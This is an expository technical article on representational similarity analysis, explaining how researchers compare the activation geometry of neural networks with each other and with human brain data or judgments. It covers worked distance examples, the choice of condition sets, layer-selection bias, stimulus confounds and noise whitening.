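# Comparing the activation geometry of neural networks with each other and with human concepts

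## What it means to compare activation geometry

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. The network's activation geometry is the set of distances between the activations that different inputs produce at a given stage of the computation. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science compare activation geometry to find out whether two networks, or a network and people, organize the same material in similar ways. For example, if one network's activations for dogs are closer to those for cats than to those for trucks, researchers can check whether the same is true of a network with a different design and different training.

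Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which compares networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which compares their intermediate activations. They point out that neither guarantees the other, so outputs alone cannot show whether two networks have similar activations.

### Activations, layers and activation patterns

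A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. For any given input, each unit has a number called its activation. The first layer computes its activations from the input, each later layer computes its own from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. A layer's activations for one input form a list of numbers, one per unit. For a layer of three units, the list might be (0.2, 1.7, 0).

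Such a list also works as a set of coordinates. Three units give a point in three-dimensional space, and a thousand units give a point in thousand-dimensional space, where distance has the same meaning. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe a region of the brain this way, with one dimension per neuron and one point per object seen.

A condition is one item whose representation someone wants to measure, such as a concept, a word or an image category. The term comes from laboratory work on the brain. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which a subject goes through a number of conditions, each typically corresponding to a distinct stimulus. An activation pattern is the list of unit activations that one condition evokes at a chosen layer, often averaged over several inputs. The patterns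 for all the conditions form a table with a row for each condition and a column for each unit.

### Why units cannot be matched one to one

Checking whether unit 1 in one network behaves like unit 1 in another is a poor way to compare them, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Shuffling a layer's units along with their connections reorders the columns of the activation table but doesn't change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 to play the same role in two networks that start training from different random weights. For this reason, Klabunde and colleagues note, most measures of representational similarity ignore the order of the units.

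Matching units is harder when the layers differ in width, because some units in the wider layer have no counterpart. Klabunde and colleagues mention that researchers commonly add columns of zeros to the narrower table or compress the wider one so that the tables are the same size. Neither method shows which units correspond to each other.

Pairing individual units makes even less sense when comparing a network with a person. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, so no voxel is the natural counterpart of a particular unit in the network. If the human data are judgments rather than brain recordings, they contain no units to pair.

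One can try to estimate a correspondence, for instance by fitting weights that predict each voxel from a combination of network units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit caution that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally require a separate dataset.

### Comparing distances instead

We can compare two systems without matching their units by comparing the distances between patterns within each one. We use the same conditions in both systems, such as dog, cat and car, and measure how far apart the patterns for each pair are. This gives two lists of distances for the same pairs in the same order, which we can compare directly even if the systems have different numbers of units.

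The square table of distances between every pair of conditions within one system is its representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. Its rows and columns both list the conditions. In the basic version the diagonal holds zeros, because each condition lies at distance zero from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so that *n* conditions yield *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct distances: 6 for 4 conditions, 1,225 for 50. Comparing two systems by comparing their RDMs is representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a name that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, gave to the procedure. (Other scores avoid the pairing of units by different means. Centered kernel alignment works with inner products between conditions, and Procrustes distance first rotates one system's patterns onto the other's.)

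An RDM records more than whether a system can tell its conditions apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit cite an fMRI study in which both V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later area, carried information about color. A decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from the recorded pattern, did best on data from V1. But in V4, and not in V1, the distances between color patterns matched the way people perceive color.

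### A worked example

Suppose network A has a layer of two units and network B a layer of three, and that the same four conditions evoke these patterns:

| Condition | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| car | (4, 3) | (6, 0, 0) |
| truck | (4, 5) | (6, 0, 1) |

The ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance will do here. To get from cat to truck in network A, one moves 3 along the first unit and 5 along the second, so the distance is √(3² + 5²) = √34, or 5.83. In network B the same pair differs by 6, 2 and 1 on the three units, which gives √(36 + 4 + 1) = √41, or 6.40. The complete RDM of network A looks like this:

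| | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.40 |
| **cat** | 1.00 | 0 | 4.24 | 5.83 |
| **car** | 5.00 | 4.24 | 0 | 2.00 |
| **truck** | 6.40 | 5.83 | 2.00 | 0 |

Six numbers above the diagonal hold everything in it. Set beside the six from network B and ranked from the shortest distance (1) to the longest (6), they give:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference in rank |
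|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–car | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 6.40 | 6.08 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| cat–car | 4.24 | 6.32 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 5.83 | 6.40 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank and *m* is the number of pairs. Here *S* is 12 and *m* is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66.

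In both networks, the two shortest distances in the table are dog–cat and car–truck, so the animals are close to each other and so are the vehicles. But the animal farther from the vehicles is the dog in network A and the cat in network B.

Correlating the raw distances instead of their ranks would have given 0.90. The four long distances in network B all lie between 6.00 and 6.40, and ranking turns those small gaps into differences of at least one whole rank. Nili and colleagues still generally recommend rank correlation because, they argue, there is seldom good reason to expect distances in one system to increase linearly with distances in another.

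By design, some changes to the activations don't affect the comparison. Swapping the two units of network A, so that cat becomes (0, 1) and truck becomes (5, 4), leaves all six distances unchanged. So does rotating the whole configuration or adding a constant to every activation of one unit. Doubling every activation in network B doubles its distances but doesn't change their ranks. Whether a comparison should ignore these changes depends on what the units mean. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that an axis runs from "bright" to "dark". A rotation would destroy that axis's meaning, and distances alone would not reveal the loss.

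### What noise means when a network is deterministic

The example treated every pattern as exact. Brain recordings are not exact, because the same picture shown twice gives two different measurements. A trained network seems to avoid this problem, because with any random components switched off, the same input produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding.

A network receives particular inputs rather than the concept "dog" itself. A language model might receive "The dog slept by the fire" or "Our neighbor's dog bit the postman", and its activations at the word "dog" differ between the two. An image network might receive a beagle on grass or a dachshund on a sofa. A researcher may put the word into a fixed template, such as "This is a dog", but another template would give different numbers. The researcher wants the average pattern over all inputs that would count as instances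 of the concept, and estimates it by averaging over the fifty or five hundred inputs actually used. Individual inputs scatter around the true average, which adds noise to the estimate. If the inputs are independent draws, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to their number.

Small errors of this kind can change the correlation a good deal. Suppose a different sample of sentences had put dog in network B at (−0.3, 0, 0) instead of at the origin, a shift of one twentieth of the distance from dog to car. The dog–truck distance then grows from 6.08 to 6.38 and exceeds the cat–car distance of 6.32. The two pairs swap ranks, *S* falls from 12 to 6, and the correlation between the networks rises from 0.66 to 0.83, even though neither network has changed.

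Noise in this sense depends on how the condition is defined. If the condition is one particular photograph of a beagle, a deterministic network has a single exact pattern for it and nothing needs to be estimated, but the result then applies only to that photograph, not to dogs in general. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a version of the RDM that shows the noise directly. Its rows use one set of pattern estimates and its columns use an independent set, so each diagonal entry compares two separate estimates of the same condition. These entries are no longer zero, and their size reflects the noise.

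### From psychology and brain recordings to networks

The reasoning behind RSA predates its name. Around 1970 the psychologist Roger Shepard argued that the mind's representation of a square need not itself be square, but should be more closely related to its representation of a rectangle than to its representation of a flash of green light. He called this match between relations among things and relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism. In 1998 Shimon Edelman based a theory of vision on it, in which the visual system has to preserve the similarities among shapes but does not have to reconstruct the shapes. *Toward direct visualization of the internal shape representation space by fMRI*, by Edelman, Grill-Spector and colleagues, applied this theory to brain imaging, using computer renderings of animals and vehicles. According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, both the subjects'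 similarity judgments and the activity in a part of the visual cortex reflected the division between categories.

Ten years later, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned the approach into a general framework. They wanted to connect three branches of neuroscience (recording brain activity, measuring behavior and building computational models), but this seemed to require a correspondence between voxels, single cells and model units. RDMs allowed comparisons without that correspondence. *Representational Similarity Analysis* demonstrated this by relating fMRI patterns from two visual regions to computational models that ranged widely in complexity. *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* applied the method to electrode recordings from monkeys and fMRI from humans, which could not be paired unit by unit. Both species had seen the same images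 of objects. In both, the patterns formed clusters for animate and inanimate things, with subclusters for faces and bodies among the animate, and the finer similarities within each category also matched across species.

The method's influence spread roughly from brains to artificial networks, but Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, had already correlated the distances between points in one network's activation space with those in another's. Their purpose was philosophical. Paul Churchland had proposed that nearness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two such spaces could count as the same only if their dimensions meant the same, which brought back the problem of sameness of meaning that the proposal was supposed to solve. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match so long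 as the distances do.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, then compared distances among the activations of the hidden units, which lie between input and output. These distances correlated above 0.87 between networks that received inputs in the same format but started from different random weights. When the hidden layer varied from 3 to 10 units, the mean correlation between networks of different width was 0.934. Distances in the hidden layer correlated at only 0.232 with distances among the raw light readings, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. The correlation fell to about 0.3 between those networks and others that received an arbitrary serial code instead of the readings. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this drop to shorter training than in their earlier experiment.

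The figure of 0.934 is probably somewhat inflated. All the networks had learned the same five labels, and five tight, well-separated clusters will raise a correlation of raw distances regardless of how the clusters, or the points within them, are arranged. The toy example showed a similar effect, with raw distances reaching a correlation of 0.90.

Current work often compares networks with the brain. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* feeds 50 natural images to several image networks, builds a 50-by-50 representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each layer, and computes the Spearman correlation between each layer's RDM and the RDM of each visual brain region in each subject.

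### What the human counterpart looks like

A human RDM can be built from behavior, without a brain scanner. For example, a person can rate how different a dog is from a truck on a scale from 0 to 10, then rate the other five pairs. These ratings fill the same six cells as the distances in network A. Nili and colleagues list other behavioral sources, namely how often people confuse two items and how long they take to tell them apart. These methods don't produce activation patterns, but the comparison requires only dissimilarities.

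Such a table is also an estimate. Kriegeskorte and Kievit stress that judging similarity requires choosing which properties to weigh, and that this choice varies with the person, the goal and the context. People's judgments and brain recordings also don't always give the same geometry. In a study they review, both the judgments and the activity in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgments also clearly separated humans from other animals and man-made from natural objects, but the cortical activity hardly did. A network's geometry could therefore match one human RDM closely and another less closely.

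### The steps in order

1. Choose the conditions, and fix a rule for which inputs count as instances of each.
2. Run the inputs through each network, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average them into one activation pattern per condition. For people, record brain activity or collect judgments on the same conditions.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of patterns within each system, and enter the distances in that system's RDM. Judgments of dissimilarity go into the RDM directly.
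4. List the conditions in the same order in both RDMs, take the distances from one side of the diagonal, and correlate the two lists.
5. Test the result. Shuffle the condition labels many times to see what correlations arise by chance, and estimate how high a score the noise in the data would have allowed.

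## Choosing the conditions and collecting the activations

Before computing any distance, a researcher decides which inputs to include, how to group them into conditions, where in the network to read the activations, and how to average them. The first two decisions determine the condition set, which is the full list of conditions and the rule for including and grouping inputs.

The dog, cat, car and truck patterns show how much the correlation between two networks can depend on the list of conditions. With all four conditions, networks A and B correlated at 0.66. Removing the cat leaves three distances that have the same order in both networks, so the correlation rises to 1. Removing the truck instead lowers it to 0.5.

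With real concepts, the data doesn't determine the list of conditions. Someone comparing networks on animals has to decide whether "beagle" is its own condition or another instance of "dog". Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that a better similarity measure can't settle this, because every measure starts from a matrix whose rows somebody has already chosen.

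### Vowels as a test case

Varying the condition set shows whether a result changes. To show that a result is wrong, one also needs to know the correct geometry, and usually that is the very thing under study. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in vowels. The sound of a vowel depends largely on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which track the height of the tongue and how far back it sits. Standard signal processing recovers both from a recording, so each vowel has a position on a plane. The distances between those positions give a reference RDM that owes nothing to the models under comparison. (A trained program did locate the vowels in the recordings, but it was not one of those models, and any mistakes it made affected all of them.)

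The recordings came from FLEURS, a corpus of read speech, in fifteen languages with between 5 vowel categories (Spanish) and 28 (English). For each language, Khaous and Wisniewski built an RDM from each of 27 representations and computed its Spearman correlation with the reference. Eight pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.900. Three sets of spectral features, which involve no learning, reached 0.854. Nine networks with random weights reached 0.502, and a vision model that received the sound as pictures reached 0.330. The question was whether pre-training recovers vowel geometry better than plain signal processing does, which depends on the gap between the first two groups. That gap, 0.046, is small compared with the 0.498 between the untrained networks and a perfect score of 1.

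### Which vowels, and how many

English has enough vowels to try many different subsets. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes. For each subset, they measured by how much the pre-trained model HuBERT Large outperformed one set of spectral features.

| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
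| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average gap. But two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect of 0.0545 they are trying to measure. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the spectral features would beat the pre-trained model in about a third of the five-vowel sets.

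The spread shrinks as the sets grow, partly because any two sets of 20 vowels out of 28 must share at least 12. Still, a small set makes the answer depend on which conditions it happens to include more than it biases the answer in one direction.

To address the possible objection that no sensible analyst picks vowels at random, Khaous and Wisniewski kept only the sets whose vowels were spread over the plane about as widely as those of the fifteen real inventories. For sets of five vowels, this cut the standard deviation by about a fifth, to 0.113, which is still twice the effect. Four statistics describing how a set covers the plane explained only a tenth of the variance in the gap, so they can't replace the list of vowels.

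Merging conditions also affects the scores. Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, following a standard grouping of vowels by the words that contain them. Scores rose by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. In HuBERT-style comparisons, the margin between a strong self-supervised model and its random-weight counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Strong models have less room to improve. This probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the spectral features, which also score high, lost ground.

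### Which inputs to admit

Phoneticians often discard very short vowels because formant estimates from them are unreliable, but the cutoff varies between studies. Khaous and Wisniewski raised it from 0 to 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, this reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

The only way to learn what a cutoff does to a comparison is apparently to rerun the comparison. Before running their analysis, Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that they could identify a harmful cutoff by checking which categories lose the most instances, and that the cutoff would do the most damage in Russian, where unstressed vowels are much reduced. Russian did lose the most data, but it ranked only fourth of the fifteen languages in how far the cutoff moved the models relative to one another. Across languages, the correlation between the check and the actual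 shift was 0.118, indistinguishable from zero. This analysis covered eight representations rather than 27, so its estimates are less precise than the others.

### Rankings of models and rankings of languages

Published comparisons often claim only that one model ranks above another, and rankings were more stable than the gaps between models. When Khaous and Wisniewski ranked all 27 representations on two random sets of 14 English vowels, the two rankings correlated at 0.926 on average. Much of that agreement comes from easy cases, such as trained models ranking above untrained ones. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations alone, the correlation was 0.838.

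With five vowels it fell to 0.313, so the ranking from one set is a poor guide to the ranking from another. In this corpus, Spanish has only five vowels, Mandarin has seven and Polish has eight. Small sets also limit the resolution of the score. Five conditions give ten distances, and a Spearman correlation over ten untied distances can change only in steps of about 0.012, which is how four models tied exactly.

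Rankings of languages, by contrast, were unstable. When the fifteen languages were ranked by how much pre-training improves on spectral features, the ranking with no duration cutoff correlated at only 0.507 with the ranking at 100 milliseconds, and the 95% interval included zero. Changing the distance formula altered the order about as much. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that claims that a speech model represents one language as well as another are less robust than they appear in published work.

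These magnitudes come from one domain, vowel geometry, and the results on composition and merging rest on English alone, because no other language in the sample has 28 categories to choose from. Khaous and Wisniewski don't claim that a comparison of object categories or emotion words would shift by the same amounts. What carries over is the reason for concern, since any RSA needs a condition set and the choice of measure comes afterwards. (RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations much alike.)

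### Where in a text to read the activations

It is fairly clear which activations belong to a vowel, because a vowel occupies a stretch of a recording. It is less clear for text, because a language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common ways to reduce these lists to one: taking the last token's list, averaging over all tokens, or taking each unit's maximum over the tokens. Averaging dilutes anything present at only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves it but is sensitive to outliers.

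In a decoder-only model, the design behind GPT and most current chatbots, a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole text. If fifty sentences begin with "The dog", the activations at "dog" are identical in every sentence, and averaging them removes no noise. Using the activations at the end of each sentence avoids this problem, but the activations for "The dog slept by the fire" then also reflect the sleeping and the fire.

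There are many other options. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, defines 19. The evidence on which method is best is mixed. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in text, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than the last token in every case, but its test favored the last token because the detector was fitted on last-token activations and then applied to the other methods. Both studies measured how well a detector finds a concept, and the best method for detection may not give the most faithful distances.

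The evidence for single words is more relevant to RSA. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared language models with human categories. Many words split into several tokens, so the study tried the first token, the last token, the average over the word's tokens and the average over the whole sentence. Across eight models, averaging over the word's tokens gave the most consistent results.

### Averaging over inputs

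After collecting activations for each input, the researcher has to combine the inputs into conditions, such as "dog" and "cat". One can average the patterns within each condition and then measure the distance between the averages, or measure the distance between every dog image and every cat image and then average the distances. For squared Euclidean distance, the second method gives the squared distance between the two mean patterns plus the variance within each condition. It therefore places a condition with more varied inputs farther from all the others, even if its mean pattern is the same. Averaging the patterns first mostly avoids this when every condition has many inputs, although the mean patterns will be noisier for conditions with fewer inputs.

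The choice between a mean and a median mattered little in the vowel study. Khaous and Wisniewski used means for the models and medians for the reference. When they switched the models to medians, the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features changed by 0.004.

### The advantage of choosing the best layer

Deep networks also have several layers to choose from, and many studies report whichever one scores highest. HuBERT Large has 25 candidate layers, so its score is the best of 25 attempts, while a baseline of spectral features gets only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this selection accounts for 46% of the reported margin between models and baselines, which had a median of 0.056.

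They found the same problem in vision, using dSprites, a set of computer-generated shapes whose known generating factors provide an exact reference. ResNet-50, a trained image network, scored 0.731 at its best layer and 0.605 at a relative depth fixed in advance for every model. Raw pixels, which have no layers to choose from, scored 0.693, so whether ResNet-50 beat them depended on how its layer was chosen.

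Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that taking the highest score across all pairs of layers can make deeper networks appear more alike simply because there are more pairs to search. The number of pairs, *M*, is the product of the two networks' depths, so two networks of 12 layers give 144 pairs and two of 24 give 576. Even if the networks are unrelated, the expected maximum can exceed the average chance score by an amount that grows with the square root of log *M*. To correct for this, they include the search in the test. They shuffle the order of one network's activations so that its inputs no longer match the other's, recompute the score for every pair of layers, keep the maximum, and repeat this many times. The real maximum then has to exceed the shuffled ones.

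The search can extend beyond layers. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) chose, for each model, the combination of layer and token pooling that best predicted brain activity. The middle layers usually predicted it best, which suggests that a fixed depth isn't neutral either, because one near the input would have put those models at a disadvantage. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore use matched depth to estimate the advantage, without claiming that matched depth removes it. One can also choose the layer on one group of conditions and compute the score on another.

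### Confounded stimuli

Even after the layer and the averaging have been chosen, a high score may come from the choice of stimuli. Suppose one system arranges objects by shape and another by how shiny they are. If the objects most alike in shape are also most alike in shininess, the two RDMs will match. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a second-order confound. An ordinary confound is a feature that predicts the category, and a second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories.

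Their simplest simulation compares two known systems, using points on a plane as stimuli. In one system, similarity depends on the straight-line distance between two points, and in the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The two geometries correlated highly when the points clustered around (1, 8) and (8, 1), but only weakly when they clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centers are 9.9 apart in both cases, but the angle between them is about 76 degrees in the first case and zero in the second, so distance and angle agree only in the first.

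Dujmović and colleagues then trained one copy of VGG-16, a standard image network, to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. In one version, they arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the first network's distances between categories. The two sets of distances were uncorrelated in a second version and negatively correlated in a third.

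The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and close to chance when it was missing, so they had learned to rely almost entirely on the pixel. Yet on images with the matched pixel positions, their RSA score with the ordinary network was near the noise ceiling, about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower with the other two arrangements, and it was also low for all three kinds of network on images without the pixel.

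Dujmović and colleagues also applied this approach to recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex for 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a small white patch to the images, positioned so that the distances between patch locations mirrored the cortical distances. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the cortex as well as one trained on natural images did.

In these simulations the researchers built the confound from the geometry it was meant to match, which shows that such a match is possible but not that it is common. The last simulation is more plausible. It used the human recordings for the 92 images from the comparison of man and monkey, but the researchers placed the pixels without consulting the brain data. They followed only the obvious hierarchy, in which animate categories are close together and, among them, faces are closer to other faces than to bodies.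 A network relying on these pixels again matched human cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave a lower score. Color, texture or any other feature that follows the same hierarchy could have a similar effect. But Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that such a confound explains any published result.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared models with people's judgments of which word in a set was the odd one out. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to above 0.5 for two older word-vector methods. In every model except GPT-2, the distances between words also varied with how concrete and how common the words were. If a list mixes concrete and abstract words, a match between a model and people may therefore mostly reflect concreteness rather than finer distinctions of meaning.

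A researcher who can name the suspect feature can build an RDM from that feature alone and check how closely it resembles the RDM of interest. *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations* (2023) did this before testing its hypotheses about brain recordings, and confirmed that no two of its candidate RDMs correlated at 0.3 or more. With natural photographs the suspect feature is often unknown, so *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) calls for experiments that alter the images to break up likely confounds. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) took this approach to a different score, based on predicting brain activity, and concluded that good predictions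 are not a good measure of alignment either.

### What a report of a comparison must state

Khaous and Wisniewski published a checklist along with a record of their own mistakes, several of which an outside reader could never have detected. Together with the recommendations of Dujmović and colleagues, it suggests that a checkable report needs at least the following:

- The name of every condition, any merging of categories, and the number of inputs behind each condition.
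- The rule for admitting inputs, and the score under several versions of that rule.
- For text, the sentences or template, the token position, and the treatment of words that split into several tokens.
- The layer, how the researcher chose it, and how many layers and pooling methods were tried.
- The exact version of each model. For six of their eleven downloaded models, Khaous and Wisniewski could no longer tell which of two versions they had used.
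- A record linking each stored activation to its input. Khaous and Wisniewski had not kept one, which is why their duration analysis stopped at eight representations.
- The numerical precision of the distances. Some patterns in untrained networks were so nearly parallel that rounding decided the order of the smallest distances, and in the worst case higher precision moved a score from 0.794 to 0.891.
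- The other features that could have produced the same RDM, and what the researcher did to rule them out.

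## Measuring the distance between two activation patterns

Once every condition has an activation pattern, a formula turns each pair of patterns into a single number. The dog, cat, car and truck example used straight-line distance. Other formulas are also common, and they can rank the same pairs differently.

### Four distance formulas

Suppose a layer has three units, and one condition evokes the pattern *x* = (0, 0, 1) while another evokes *y* = (2, 2, 4). The formulas below use the inner product *x* · *y*, which multiplies the two activations of each unit and adds the results. The length ‖*x*‖ is the square root of *x* · *x*, and *x̄* is the mean of *x* over its units. The noise covariance matrix *C* has each unit's noise variance on its diagonal and the noise covariance between each pair of units elsewhere. Here, units 1 and 2 each have noise variance 1, and their noise covariance is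 0.6. Unit 3 has noise variance 9, and its noise is uncorrelated with that of the other two.

| Distance | Formula | Value here | Changes that have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | ‖*x* − *y*‖² | 17 | Adding the same vector to both patterns |
| Cosine | 1 − *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖) | 0.18 | Multiplying either pattern by a positive number |
| Pearson correlation | The cosine distance between *x* − *x̄* and *y* − *ȳ* | 0 | The same, and adding a constant to every unit of either pattern |
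| Squared Mahalanobis | (*x* − *y*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *y*) | 6 | Adding the same vector to both patterns, or rescaling the units along with their noise |

The correlation distance is 0 because *y* is *x* doubled, with 2 added to every unit. Only the added 2 affects the cosine distance, while both changes affect the Euclidean distance.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the direction of the noise. Units 1 and 2 tend to rise and fall together by chance, so a difference in which both rise is weak evidence that the conditions differ. If *y* were (2, −2, 4), the squared Euclidean distance would still be 17, but the squared Mahalanobis distance would be 21 instead of 6.

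All four are squared Euclidean distances between patterns that have been prepared differently. Scaling both patterns to length 1 and halving the squared Euclidean distance between them gives the cosine distance. Doing the same after subtracting each pattern's own mean gives the correlation distance. Researchers often leave distances squared because squared distances add up over perpendicular directions (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025, *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

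### Distances from inner products

One table of inner products is enough to compute both Euclidean and cosine distances. Let *k*ᵢⱼ be the inner product of the patterns for conditions *i* and *j*, so that *k*ᵢᵢ is the squared length of pattern *i*. Multiplying out the squared difference gives

‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² = *k*ᵢᵢ + *k*ⱼⱼ − 2*k*ᵢⱼ,

and the cosine distance is 1 − *k*ᵢⱼ / √(*k*ᵢᵢ*k*ⱼⱼ). For the pair above, the squared lengths are 1 and 24 and the inner product is 4. The squared Euclidean distance is therefore 1 + 24 − 8 = 17, and the cosine distance is 1 − 4/√24 = 0.18.

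*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) divides this table by the number of units and shows that the result fully determines the representational geometry. If the noise is Gaussian, it also determines how well a decoder could read any feature of the conditions from the activity.

The inner products contain information about where the patterns lie relative to the origin, which the Euclidean distances lack. Four conditions have ten distinct inner products but only six distances. Shifting every pattern by the same amount changes the inner products, and therefore the cosine distances, but not the Euclidean distances. Cosine distance therefore requires a meaningful zero point. In the earlier example, the dog pattern was all zeros in both networks, so its cosine distance from any other pattern would be undefined.

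### Noise whitening

To compute a Mahalanobis distance, one can first transform the patterns so that the noise has equal variance in every direction and no correlations, then measure ordinary Euclidean distance. This transformation is noise whitening, and it has five steps:

1. For each input, subtract the mean pattern of its condition. The remainders, or residuals, show how inputs scatter within conditions.
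2. Compute the covariance of the residuals for every pair of units. This gives the sample covariance matrix *S*.
3. Shrink *S* toward a simpler matrix to obtain a usable estimate of *C*.
4. Find the perpendicular directions along which the estimated noise is uncorrelated, and the noise variance along each.
5. Divide each pattern's coordinate along each of these directions by the noise standard deviation there. (Rotating back to the original units is optional, since rotation doesn't change distances.)

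In the example, the noise in units 1 and 2 has variance 1.6 along the direction where they rise together and 0.4 along the direction where one rises as the other falls. The patterns differ by (2, 2) on these units. This difference lies entirely along the first direction and has squared length 8, so it contributes 8/1.6 = 5. Unit 3 contributes 9/9 = 1, for a total of 6.

The third step is essential for language models because their layers have so many units. One layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 8,192 units, so its covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries. With 50 concepts and 100 sentences for each, the 5,000 residuals can vary in at most 4,950 directions, because subtracting each concept's mean removes one. The estimated noise is therefore zero in at least 3,242 directions, and step 5 would divide by zero. Even with somewhat more inputs than units, the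 smallest estimated variances tend to be too small, and dividing by them exaggerates differences along those directions.

Shrinkage replaces *S* with (1 − λ)*S* + λ*D*, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and *D* is usually the diagonal of *S* or a multiple of the identity matrix. If every unit varies, either choice of *D* makes the estimate invertible for any λ above 0. In the example, shrinking halfway toward the diagonal lowers the covariance between units 1 and 2 from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the squared distance from 6 to 7.15. Shrinking all the way to the diagonal raises the squared distance to 9. Full shrinkage to the diagonal is the same as univariate normalization, which divides each unit by its own noise standard deviation and ignores correlations.

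Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) report in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that standard methods can estimate a good λ from the data. They advise against using the sample covariance directly unless the dataset is unusually large. In their tests, univariate normalization was always better than none. Full whitening with shrinkage helped in some cases and never made it harder to tell competing models apart.

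Whitening changes what a distance in a network measures. The residuals for "dog" include the difference between a beagle and a dachshund, which is real information in the network rather than measurement error. After whitening, the distance reflects how easily a linear decoder could separate the conditions given that variation, rather than how far apart their mean patterns lie in the original activation space.

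The choice of λ may also matter especially for language models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for its true and false statements varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. If the noise is similarly concentrated, whitening with little shrinkage greatly enlarges differences along the thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary.

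Their main comparison used probes, linear classifiers that here separate true statements from false ones. They wanted to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another. Plain cosine similarity between the two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in this performance, and weighting the directions by the covariance of the test data raised this to 98%. Giving every direction equal weight can therefore hide much of a relationship. The result doesn't test noise whitening, because the measure compares probe weights rather than activations and gives more weight to high-variance directions, whereas whitening gives them less.

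### How noise lengthens distances

Noise makes estimated distances too large on average. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that when there are many units, most of the noise is perpendicular to the line between two patterns, so it pushes them apart.

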